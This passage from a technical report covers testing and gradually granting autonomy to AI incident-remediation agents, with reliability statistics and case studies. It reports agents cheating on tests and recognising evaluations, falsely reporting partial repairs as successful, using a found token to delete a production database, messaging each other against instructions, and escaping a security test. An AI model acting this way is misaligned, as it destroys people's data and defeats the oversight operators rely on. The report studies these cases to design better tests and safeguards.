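The conservative method reaches 95% confidence after 173 passes, compared with the 299 needed without prior evidence. But if the operator starts with only 50% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%, the method needs 326 passes. Weak prior evidence can therefore make the conservative method require more passes than the simple bound.

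Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, found a much larger difference. They calculated how many clean runs would justify 99% confidence that the next 46 would also succeed. An observer who considers every failure rate equally likely needs 4,602 clean runs. An observer who specifies only how likely the rate is to fall in each of three ranges needs 46,861, even though the two observers agree on those probabilities. One failure raises the totals to 9,229 and 52,320.

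Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, object to this kind of caution, arguing that it is "better to be candid than conservative". A pessimistic bound can mislead an operator who uses it to compare costs. After 300 passes, the bound is 20 harmful actions a year, but an observer who considers every failure rate equally likely would expect about seven. If engineers make ten such mistakes a year, an operator relying on the bound would wrongly favour the engineers. Operators should use the bound to set a safety limit and the expected number to compare costs.

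The operator also needs grounds for the prior belief. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, use an older system's failure history as evidence about its replacement. An earlier version's record at L2, where people approve each action, could provide similar evidence if the operator counts the proposals that people rejected. But the new version may have faults that the old one lacked, so the operator should not simply add the two records.

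In a follow-up article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini note that cheaper computing has made much longer tests possible. The main doubt may then be whether the test software and oracle are correct. If an oracle detects only half of harmful repairs, 300 passes put the upper bound on the rate of harmful repairs at 2% instead of 1%. No number of tests will reveal a kind of harm that the oracle never detects. Fu and colleagues cite a study of SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, in which 7.8% of all patches were counted as correct even though they failed the developers' own tests.

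### Why a pass may not carry over to production

Even a large set of correctly scored tests may not predict how the component will behave in production. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state the necessary assumption that, whatever happened beforehand, the chance of the tested behaviour in real use never exceeds the chance measured from the prepared test states. Passing the tests does not verify this, because a component that drains the right node on a fresh test cluster might choose the wrong one after six hours of other repairs.

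#### Training-data contamination

A language model may pass a replay test by reproducing an answer from its training data. If published reports describe 100 of the 300 incidents in a replay set, the operator should leave those out, which raises the bound to 1.5%. The operator can also change the facts of an incident so that the published answer is wrong. For example, testers could keep the symptoms of a well-known network outage but make a full disk the cause. If the component still identifies the network as the cause, it may be repeating the published account.

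Two of Incident-Arena's three applications are public, so Fu and colleagues inject new faults into them. Testers who build a private set of incidents should also replace any they have sent to a model provider that may train on customer data.

#### Evaluation awareness

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave more carefully than it would in production. Needham and colleagues (2025) tested this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, which Fu and colleagues cite. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored an AUC of 0.83, meaning that, given one test and one real interaction, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That model is now more than a year old, and newer ones may be better at recognising tests.

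By 2026, Fu and colleagues were designing Incident-Arena to avoid such cues. They removed formatting and phrases typical of AI writing from the instructions and told the agent only what it needed to know. This makes the test harder to recognise, but models may still recognise it. They also used GPT-6 Astra to look for attempts to cheat, such as searching for solution files, and found suspicious behaviour by every model. The automated judges sometimes disagreed, so the exact rates are uncertain. An agent that looks for a solution file is probably not treating the incident as real, although cheating does not prove that the agent knows it is being tested.

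Suppose a component recognises 80% of its tests as tests and never makes a mistake in those. Only the other 60 of its 300 passes would then be evidence about its normal behaviour, and the operator usually can't tell which 60 they are. With 60 passes, the bound would be 4.9%.

The operator can look for the problem by running the component in shadow mode, where it proposes repairs for live incidents but carries none out. The operator can later replay the same incidents and compare the first action the component proposes in replay with the first it proposed live. Later actions are less comparable, because in shadow mode the component may notice that its repairs have no effect. If it proposes more drains live than in replay, possible causes include evaluation awareness and evidence missing from the snapshot.

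### Changes that require a retest

A test result applies only to the tested version of the component and platform. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a bug fix can introduce a new fault, and that the possible loss of reliability has no limit. Small changes can also greatly affect an AI agent, as the renamed label did in RetryBench.

| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| The language model, including a minor update or a backup model | Everything |
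| The prompt, the tool descriptions or the examples the component retrieves | All replays, and failure injections for every action it may take alone |
| A repair tool, such as a drain command that now retries automatically | Every injected fault that uses the tool, including lost replies |
| The GPUs, scheduler or communication library | Every action that depends on that part, after measuring healthy performance again |
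| The mix of incidents | The types that have become more common |
| The oracle or a reference answer | The scores of saved runs; repeat any run that lacks the necessary evidence |

Some model providers may update a model without changing its name. The operator should request a fixed version where possible and run a small set of tests every day. With 30 tests a day, the operator has a 96% chance of seeing at least one failure on a given day if the failure rate jumps to 10%, but only 60% if it rises to 3%. Daily tests can catch a serious change quickly, but they can't replace a full retest.

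### A worked promotion rule

The rule below is an illustration, not an industry standard. It would move the running example's component from L2 to L3 for one action. The operator expects 400 drains and 700 false alarms a year, and decides it can tolerate eight wrong drains during real stalls and seven during false alarms.

| Part of the rule | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Action class | Drain one GPU node when a training job of up to 64 GPUs has stalled; restarts and rollbacks still need approval |
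| Evidence from real faults | 149 different incident families, injected into a live test cluster, with three variants of each and no harmful action in any |
| Evidence from false alarms | 299 unrelated recorded pauses in which the job resumed by itself, with no drain in any |
| Bound | At most 2% wrong drains in real stalls and 1% in false alarms, each with 95% confidence |
| Expiry | Six months, or as soon as a change in the previous table occurs |
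| Grounds for demotion | Any drain that destroys data or exceeds the permitted scope, or two wrong drains in a batch of 20 |

The operator chooses the incident families at random from the operational profile and adds tests for rare or silent faults. A family counts as one test and fails if any of its variants fails, so the operator does not have to estimate the correlation between variants. Tests of stalled jobs have to run on a live system because the record of a stalled job cannot show what would have happened if a drain had been tried. Recorded pauses can be used to test false alarms because the correct action is to do nothing, and the record already shows the result.

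If one incident family fails, the operator may fix the component and continue, but the failure still counts. Salako and Muhammad, citing earlier work by Littlewood and Wright, recommend this because the fix may not have made the component more reliable. The new version has to bring the total to 236 families without a second failure. If the fix does nothing, this rule would still promote a component with a 2% failure rate 7.5% of the time. Starting again with 149 new families would promote it 9.6% of the time.

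The demotion rule also has to allow for some bad luck. The component makes about 200 drains in six months, or ten batches of 20. Over that period, it has about a 4% chance of making two mistakes in the same batch if its error rate is 0.5%, and about a 46% chance if its error rate is 2%. After a demotion, the component returns to L2 and needs approval for every drain.

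## What happened when remediation components acted in production

Besides testing a remediation component, an operator can watch it handle live incidents before giving it more authority. LeadDev, a publication for engineering leaders, recommends starting in shadow mode, in which the component applies no fixes. The component can then move to L2, where each action needs approval, and finally to L3, where it acts on its own within set limits.

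### What each stage can reveal

| Stage | What it adds to a pre-deployment test | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | How the component handles today's mix of incidents, including false alarms and late data | What its proposals would have done when engineers did something else |
| Approval of each action | Whether approved repairs work on the real platform, and which proposals engineers reject | What the rejected proposals would have done |
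| Bounded autonomy | Slow effects, such as a shrinking pool of spare nodes, and clashes with other automation | How the component would handle incidents outside its limits |

Suppose the component shadows engineers through 100 stalled training jobs. In 70 of them, it proposes the repair the engineer then carries out, and 63 of those jobs recover. In the other 30, the engineer does something else, so the outcome of the component's repair is unknown, and its overall recovery rate could be anywhere from 63% to 93%. If the engineers recovered 85 of the 100 jobs, the operator cannot tell whether the component would have done better or worse. Running a hardware test on every node the component proposed draining would show whether those nodes were faulty, but not whether the jobs would have recovered.

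Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, suggests a trial much like shadow mode. A team picks its noisiest alert, gives an agent read access to the monitoring data, and has it post its findings before any engineer looks. After two weeks, the team counts how often the engineers concluded something the agent had not. The trial takes little effort and uses real alerts, but engineers who read the agent's answer first are more likely to agree with it. The noisiest alert may also be a poor choice, because if it fires 40 times and only two are real, an agent that always answers "false alarm" will be right 95% of the time.

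Once engineers approve each action, the operator sees what the approved repairs do, but it also needs to know how carefully engineers review the proposals. It can test this by mixing in deliberately wrong proposals that the platform will refuse to run. If engineers approve 10 of 50 wrong proposals, they probably miss about one in five.

### Google's AI Operator

Google's AI Operator has worked on thousands of incidents, though it acts alone only in minor ones. After each repair it waits for a set time, then stops if the alert has cleared. Otherwise it investigates again and tries another repair. This lets it recover from a failed first repair, but a cleared alert doesn't always mean the system is healthy, as when the second copy of a late pipeline job filled the feature table with duplicates.

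Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that AI Operator sends its requests to a separate control program instead of running commands on the platform directly. The program turns each request into a specific plan and does a dry run, which predicts what the plan would change without changing anything. It also confirms that the action relates to an open incident and checks for other actions already under way. If the risk seems high or the platform is in an unusual state, the program downgrades the request from L3 to L2 and refers it to an engineer. Engineers can also use a "Red Button" to pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw L3 authority everywhere.

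These safeguards limit the damage from a bad decision, but they don't show whether a decision is right. A dry run of "drain node 17" could list the jobs that would have to move and the spare machines left, but it could not show that node 17 was causing the stall. The platform might also change between the dry run and the real command. Testers should therefore test the safeguards too, for example by pressing the stop button halfway through a ten-node drain and checking what state the nodes are in.

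Automatic downgrades also make the component's record less informative. If the control program sends every risky request to an engineer, most of the repairs that the component makes alone will be easy. A 99% success rate on those repairs would be weak evidence of how it would perform without the downgrades.

The best-supported figure in Google's paper is a 10% cut in the average time to mitigate an incident, from A/B tests of a feature that suggests a likely cause and next steps to the on-call engineer. The engineer still chose and carried out the repair, so the tests did not measure autonomous repair. The paper also reports a cut of roughly 44% for incidents supported by AI-generated investigation dashboards, but does not describe how Google measured it.

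Papapanagiotou and colleagues give no success rate for the repairs that AI Operator makes on its own. Neither their paper nor Datadog's account of Bits compares test scores with live results, so an outsider cannot tell from either how well a high replay score predicts performance in production.

### Azure's randomised repairs

Microsoft has tested automated repairs more directly, by choosing them at random in production. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes Narya, a system that predicts when one of Azure's host machines will fail and selects a response for the customers' virtual machines (VMs) running on it. Its options include doing nothing, placing no new VMs on the host, moving the VMs to another host while they run, and rebooting.

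Azure had previously handled every suspect host the same way. It stopped placing new VMs on the host, tried to move the existing ones, waited seven days, forced off any that remained, and sent the host for repair. The engineers therefore could not learn how other responses would have worked. If the host was still healthy after a week, forcing VMs off it also interrupted customers unnecessarily.

Narya assigns each action a probability. For one kind of warning, it might do nothing for 10% of hosts, stop placing new VMs on 60%, and move the VMs off the remaining 30%. It then compares how often customers' VMs were interrupted under each action. The researchers set the probabilities in two ways. An A/B test keeps them fixed until one action is clearly better, then always uses that action. A bandit algorithm gradually shifts towards the action that seems to work best, so fewer customers get the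 worse actions. It keeps trying the others so that it can detect when the best action changes.

The measure of success is the number of interruptions per 100 VMs per year:

Rate = interruptions / total VM-days × 365 × 100

If 1,000 VMs run for 73 days and suffer 20 interruptions, the rate is 20/73,000 × 36,500 = 10 interruptions per 100 VM-years. The rate counts every reboot or lost connection that customers experience, including those caused by the repair. Checking only whether the suspect host had recovered would miss interruptions caused by the repair.

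Over nine experiments, Narya reduced interruptions by an average of 26% compared with the fixed treatment. Always choosing the best action would have reduced them by 35%, so Narya achieved about three-quarters of the possible reduction. This is strong evidence because the experiments randomly assigned repairs to hosts running customers' VMs.

The experiments could also reveal changes that an old set of incidents would miss. Levy and colleagues explain that restarting a suspect host may work well while most hardware problems are temporary, but become a poor choice as permanent faults grow more common. Warning signs can change too. A drop in processor speed may signal a coming failure until a software update starts slowing healthy processors to save energy. A component that had learned the old rule would pass every replay from before the update and then start moving VMs off healthy hosts.

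Narya chooses from a short list of actions that engineers had already judged acceptable, and it does not use a language model. Its results support running live experiments on such a list, but they provide little evidence about an agent that can write its own commands. An operator should not randomise an action that could do serious harm, such as a rollback that might ruin a month of training.

Azure's later system, AFPD, builds on Narya and became operational in 2024. According to Microsoft's *Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime*, it further cut reboots by more than 36%. AFPD combines prediction, detection and repair, so the figure does not show how much of the improvement came from choosing better repairs.

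### Repairing data jobs at Netflix

Netflix has automated repairs to its data-processing jobs. Its earlier system, Pensive, uses rules to search a failed job's logs for known error patterns. According to The Stack, these rules indicate whether the platform or the user's code is at fault and whether the error is likely to be temporary. If the error is likely to be temporary, the scheduler retries the step. According to a summary in thenote.app's *Netflix TechBlog*, Pensive covered about half of failures, and engineers constantly had to update the rules by hand.

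In 2024, Netflix published a post about adding machine learning to this system. Parsers VC's *The Rise of Auto Remediation*, a secondhand summary, reports that the new version fixed 56% of memory-related errors and halved the cost of those failures.

Failed data jobs are a sensible place to start with autonomous repair. If the software picks the wrong memory setting, the job usually just fails again, and the operator finds out quickly. Draining a node or changing a table can do more lasting harm. Operators should still check the data a repaired job produces, as well as whether it finishes.

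### An investigator that cannot make changes

Kiro, AWS's AI coding tool, sends its users' requests to language models from several companies. The team that runs this service uses an agent to investigate alarms. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 one Sunday morning, when a model's responses were stalling partway through. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later.

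The agent narrowed the problem to a software bug or a shortage of capacity and recommended a next step. The engineer decided whether to escalate the incident or fix the bug. A component with L3 authority would have had to make that choice itself, so a good investigation is only partial evidence that the agent could safely act alone.

The agent has read-only access to the team's AWS accounts, so it cannot restart a server or change a setting there. It reads data in 96.9% of its tool calls, and Somarouthu notes that the team can place controls on the rest. The agent drafts new playbooks after unfamiliar incidents, but engineers review them.

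Live investigations have also found problems that a small test system might not contain. In one case, errors on a new model looked like a general lack of capacity. The agent matched every error to the record of where its request had gone and found that 96.5% came from two isolated groups of servers. This led to the discovery of a hidden bug in another service.

Engineers have corrected the agent hundreds of times, and the system stores each correction and supplies it to every later session. This can stop the agent from repeating a mistake, but a bad correction could also affect every future investigation. Somarouthu reports that the software for capturing corrections once accepted whatever text was pending. An operator should therefore treat new corrections like any other change to the prompt and rerun the tests.

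### The AWS outage of October 2025

Automated repairs can cause serious trouble even without AI. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how ordinary automation contributed to an outage of more than 14 hours in the company's Northern Virginia region. The outage began with DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on.

One program, the Planner, writes plans that list the network addresses for DynamoDB. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put these plans into effect. On the night of 19 October, two Enactors interfered with each other:

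1. Enactor A checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, which it was.
2. Enactor A then ran into unusual delays and had to keep retrying.
3. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans, and Enactor B applied the latest one.
4. Enactor B began deleting plans much older than its own.
5. Enactor A finally wrote its old plan over the new one.
6. Enactor B's clean-up deleted that old plan, which removed every address for DynamoDB in the region.

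The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could fix, so engineers had to repair it by hand. They restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m., but other services had already begun to fail.

AWS uses management software to run the physical servers behind EC2, its service for renting virtual machines. Each server needs a current lease, a record that the management software is in contact with it. Many leases expired during a DynamoDB outage. When DynamoDB returned, the software tried to renew so many leases at once that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. This was a metastable failure, and AWS had no established procedure for it. Engineers eventually reduced the incoming work and restarted some instances of the management software.

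Later, a health checker tested new machines before their network settings had arrived. It marked healthy equipment as faulty and took it out of service, then put it back when the next check passed. The extra work slowed the health checks, which triggered an automatic failover that removed more capacity. Engineers turned off the automatic failover at 9:36 a.m. to bring the healthy equipment back.

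When credentials expired on machines running Redshift, AWS's data warehouse, automation tried to replace the machines. EC2 could not launch new ones, so the replacements stalled and left some customers' data warehouses unavailable. A remediation component that drains GPU nodes without checking for spares could easily do the same to training jobs.

| What went wrong | Test that could have exposed it | Could testers have known to run it? |
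|---|---|---|
| An old plan replaced a newer one | Pause one Enactor after its check, let another finish, then release the first during the clean-up | Yes in general, but the exact timing was hard to foresee |
| Lease renewals overwhelmed EC2's managers | Cut off DynamoDB until most leases expire, then restore it at full scale | Yes, since every dependency can fail and return |
| Failover removed healthy capacity | Make health checks alternate between pass and fail | Yes, since health checks are often unreliable |
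| Redshift tried to replace machines when none were available | Block new machines, then let credentials expire | Yes, though it combines two separate problems |

Replaying old incidents would probably not have exposed the first fault, which AWS describes as an unlikely interaction. A test with random delays could easily have missed it too, because the fault occurred only if Enactor A wrote its plan in the short time between the start of the clean-up and the deletion. Testers can search for such faults more systematically by pausing a program between each check and the action that depends on it, and changing the system before the program resumes. In the running example, they could use up the spare nodes after the component confirms that three are available, and then let it send the drain command.

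The lease failure depended on scale. As an invented example, suppose the managers can renew 100 leases a second and each attempt expires after five minutes. They can renew 30,000 leases before the attempts start to expire. A test with 1,000 servers would finish in ten seconds and show no problem, while a region with 50,000 could get stuck. Testers without 50,000 servers could slow the managers down until the small system has the same ratio of work to capacity as the large region.

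The outage also included a misleading response of the kind AgentCheck injects. AWS had designed its support site to bypass an account service if that service failed. During the outage, the service returned invalid answers instead of failing, and the site blocked legitimate users. The site would have passed a test that only switched the account service off.

Afterwards, AWS disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix them. It also began building tests of the EC2 recovery process and a limit on how much capacity failover can remove. The limit should help even when the health checks fail in a way nobody has tested.

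### The PocketOS deletion

In 2026, an AI coding agent reportedly deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* bases its account largely on posts by the founder, Jer Crane. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task when it found that its credentials did not match. It then found an access token stored elsewhere and used it to delete the database and its backups in nine seconds.

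According to Crane, the deletion required no confirmation, and the token had no limits on its permissions. The company restored a partial backup, but significant gaps remained. The agent later wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. That explanation may be wrong, since a language model can produce a plausible reason for an action that isn't the actual cause.

Replay could have revealed part of the problem if the snapshot contained the token and the tester noticed the agent proposing to use it. But PocketOS would first have needed a record of a similar credential failure. Failure injection is a better test. Testers could give the agent a credential that doesn't work, leave a more powerful token in a nearby file, and see whether the agent uses it. The token should work only on a disposable database.

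Someone could have thought to run that test, because expired credentials and forgotten tokens are both common. They would only have had to ask what the agent might do after a refusal, without predicting that it would delete a database. Two checks that do not involve AI would also have helped: listing everything the token could do, and deleting a test database to see whether its backups survived.

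Removing the agent's access to the token would have been safer than telling it not to delete anything. LeadDev recommends a separate policy engine that can stop the agent's plan if it breaks a rule, such as never deleting a database. But the engine would have to control the agent's access to the hosting provider, because otherwise the agent could bypass the rule by using the token to contact the provider directly.

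### Rebuilding incidents to test their causes

After an incident, a test can show whether the reported cause could have produced the harm. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, built a framework called ROGUE-AI to do this. AI agents build two copies of the situation described in a news story or company report. One copy contains the suspected hazard, and the control is as similar as possible without it. An agent from another company reviews both copies, and ordinary code checks whether any harm occurred.

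The effect of the hazard is the difference between two probabilities:

Effect = P(harm with the hazard) − P(harm without it)

In one of the rebuilt incidents, from July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's production database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to make changes. The report attributed the deletion to development work and the live site sharing a database. In the rebuilt version, the user asks an agent to fix a broken search feature. The project's tests recreate a table in the shared database, so an agent that runs them to check its fix erases 1,206 production records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database.

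Models deleted the production rows in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. This supports the report's explanation, but results varied widely between models. GPT-5.6-luna deleted nothing in 60 further sessions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted the rows in one of three sessions, so most of the deletions probably came from the other models. An operator that tested only GPT-5.6-luna might conclude that the shared database was safe, then lose data after switching models.

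Across 108 rebuilt incidents, the five main models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% without it. In the main experiment, at least one of the five models caused the harm in 57 of the 108 incidents (53%). The paper's overall reproduction rate of 89% includes later attempts with older models or revised set-ups.

The researchers found that differences between the rebuilt incidents explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between models explained only 2%. So for most incidents, the agent's access and task mattered more than its model. An operator may gain more from separating test and production databases than from buying a stronger model.

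Well-timed warnings reduced harm. The researchers used incidents that had already caused a model trouble. After each tool result, they added a note naming the hazard and its consequence, such as that the tests would erase the production database. Harm fell to one of 40 sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% of sessions for the other models. It stayed between 83% and 98% with an unrelated note of the same length, and repeating the user's rule left it at 67% to 80%. On a training platform, a drain command could display a similar warning that a node holds the only copy of a recent checkpoint.

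Asking a simulated user for confirmation prevented all harm, but it could also stop useful work. GPT-5.6-luna completed only 7 of 27 tasks when it needed confirmation, while the other four models completed most of theirs. An operator testing an approval step should count unfinished repairs as well as prevented mistakes.

Twelve incidents were never reproduced, mostly because the reports left out what the agent had seen and done beforehand. One was a version of a reported case in which Kiro deleted and recreated a cloud environment. Press reports blamed the AI for an AWS outage, while Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls. The failed replication does not settle that dispute, but it shows why an operator should save the model version, prompt, conversation and tool results from every serious incident.

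To check whether their simplified test software gave realistic results, Wang, Alam and colleagues also ran ten of the incidents through two commercial coding agents. Codex caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions, the same as its model in the test software. Claude Code caused harm in 3 of 30, and its model in the test software did so in 4 of 30. The totals are close, but in both products all the harm came from one incident. The products also ran in isolated containers, so this compares two kinds of test and does not show how well either predicts live performance.

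### Should agents respond first?

Tane argues that AI agents should respond first to alerts and page a person only when they encounter something new. His strongest reason is that companies designed their alerts around the limits of human attention. Engineers set high thresholds to avoid waking someone for a 3% slowdown, so small problems can grow unnoticed. An agent could investigate every weak signal. AI tools have also made writing software much faster, so engineers who investigate each failure by hand may struggle to keep up.

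The Kiro team's 13-minute investigation supports this argument. So does Anthropic's *Claude on call*, in which an engineer recalls asking Claude one evening why about 44 tests were not running. Claude found that they had disappeared when someone turned on a feature that morning. The engineer would previously have expected such a problem to take an hour. Both examples come from companies that sell these tools, and Tane is building a company based on his proposal. Both examples also involve investigation, where a mistake usually does less damage than a bad repair.

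Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, accepts that agents will handle many incidents successfully, but worries about a rare, complex one in which their attempts to help make things worse. The people who join must then understand the original failure, what the agents did, and how the two interacted. They may also have to counteract agents that are still trying to repair the system.

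Hochstein's argument draws on control theory. A controller has to be complex enough to handle the many states its system can reach, but that complexity makes the whole system harder for people to understand when it fails. He cites the crash of Air France flight 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as cases where unexpected behaviour by automation contributed. He also expects agents to behave in ways that a human colleague would not. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

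ROGUE-AI recreated an early step in that incident, when agents began asking one another for help. When a settings file listed a shared message board, 11 of 35 agents that could not finish their task posted requests on it. When the file listed a read-only site instead, none of 70 agents did. In another run, 39 of 50 agents that could not finish posted even though the researchers had forbidden them to message one another. Those agents had also received information about scoring that was missing from the original incident, so the figures are not directly comparable. Even so, operators should not assume that an instruction will keep several repair agents from coordinating.

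The AWS outage shows that part of Hochstein's scenario can happen with software much simpler than an AI agent. Automatic failover was removing healthy equipment, and engineers had to switch it off before they could restore service. An agent could be harder to understand because it might try a different repair each time.

Tane's proposal depends on agents paging an engineer when they need help. In Incident-Arena, agents that had only partly completed a repair involving several faults usually reported success, so in production they might never page anyone.

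Tane may be right about ordinary incidents and Hochstein about rare disasters. Suppose agents save an hour of work in each of 1,000 incidents but make one outage 20 hours longer. The operator saves far more engineering time than it loses, but if the outage leaves 10,000 GPUs idle, the extra 20 hours waste 200,000 GPU-hours. The average repair time would still look excellent, even though it leaves out most of that loss.

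An operator can prepare for Hochstein's scenario by testing the handover. On a test cluster, the remediation component could drain two healthy nodes, restart a job from the wrong checkpoint, and only then page an engineer who has not seen the incident. Testers would measure how long the engineer takes to stop the component, find out what it changed, and recover the job. They should repeat the exercise without the component's activity log, since the same outage might make the log unavailable too.
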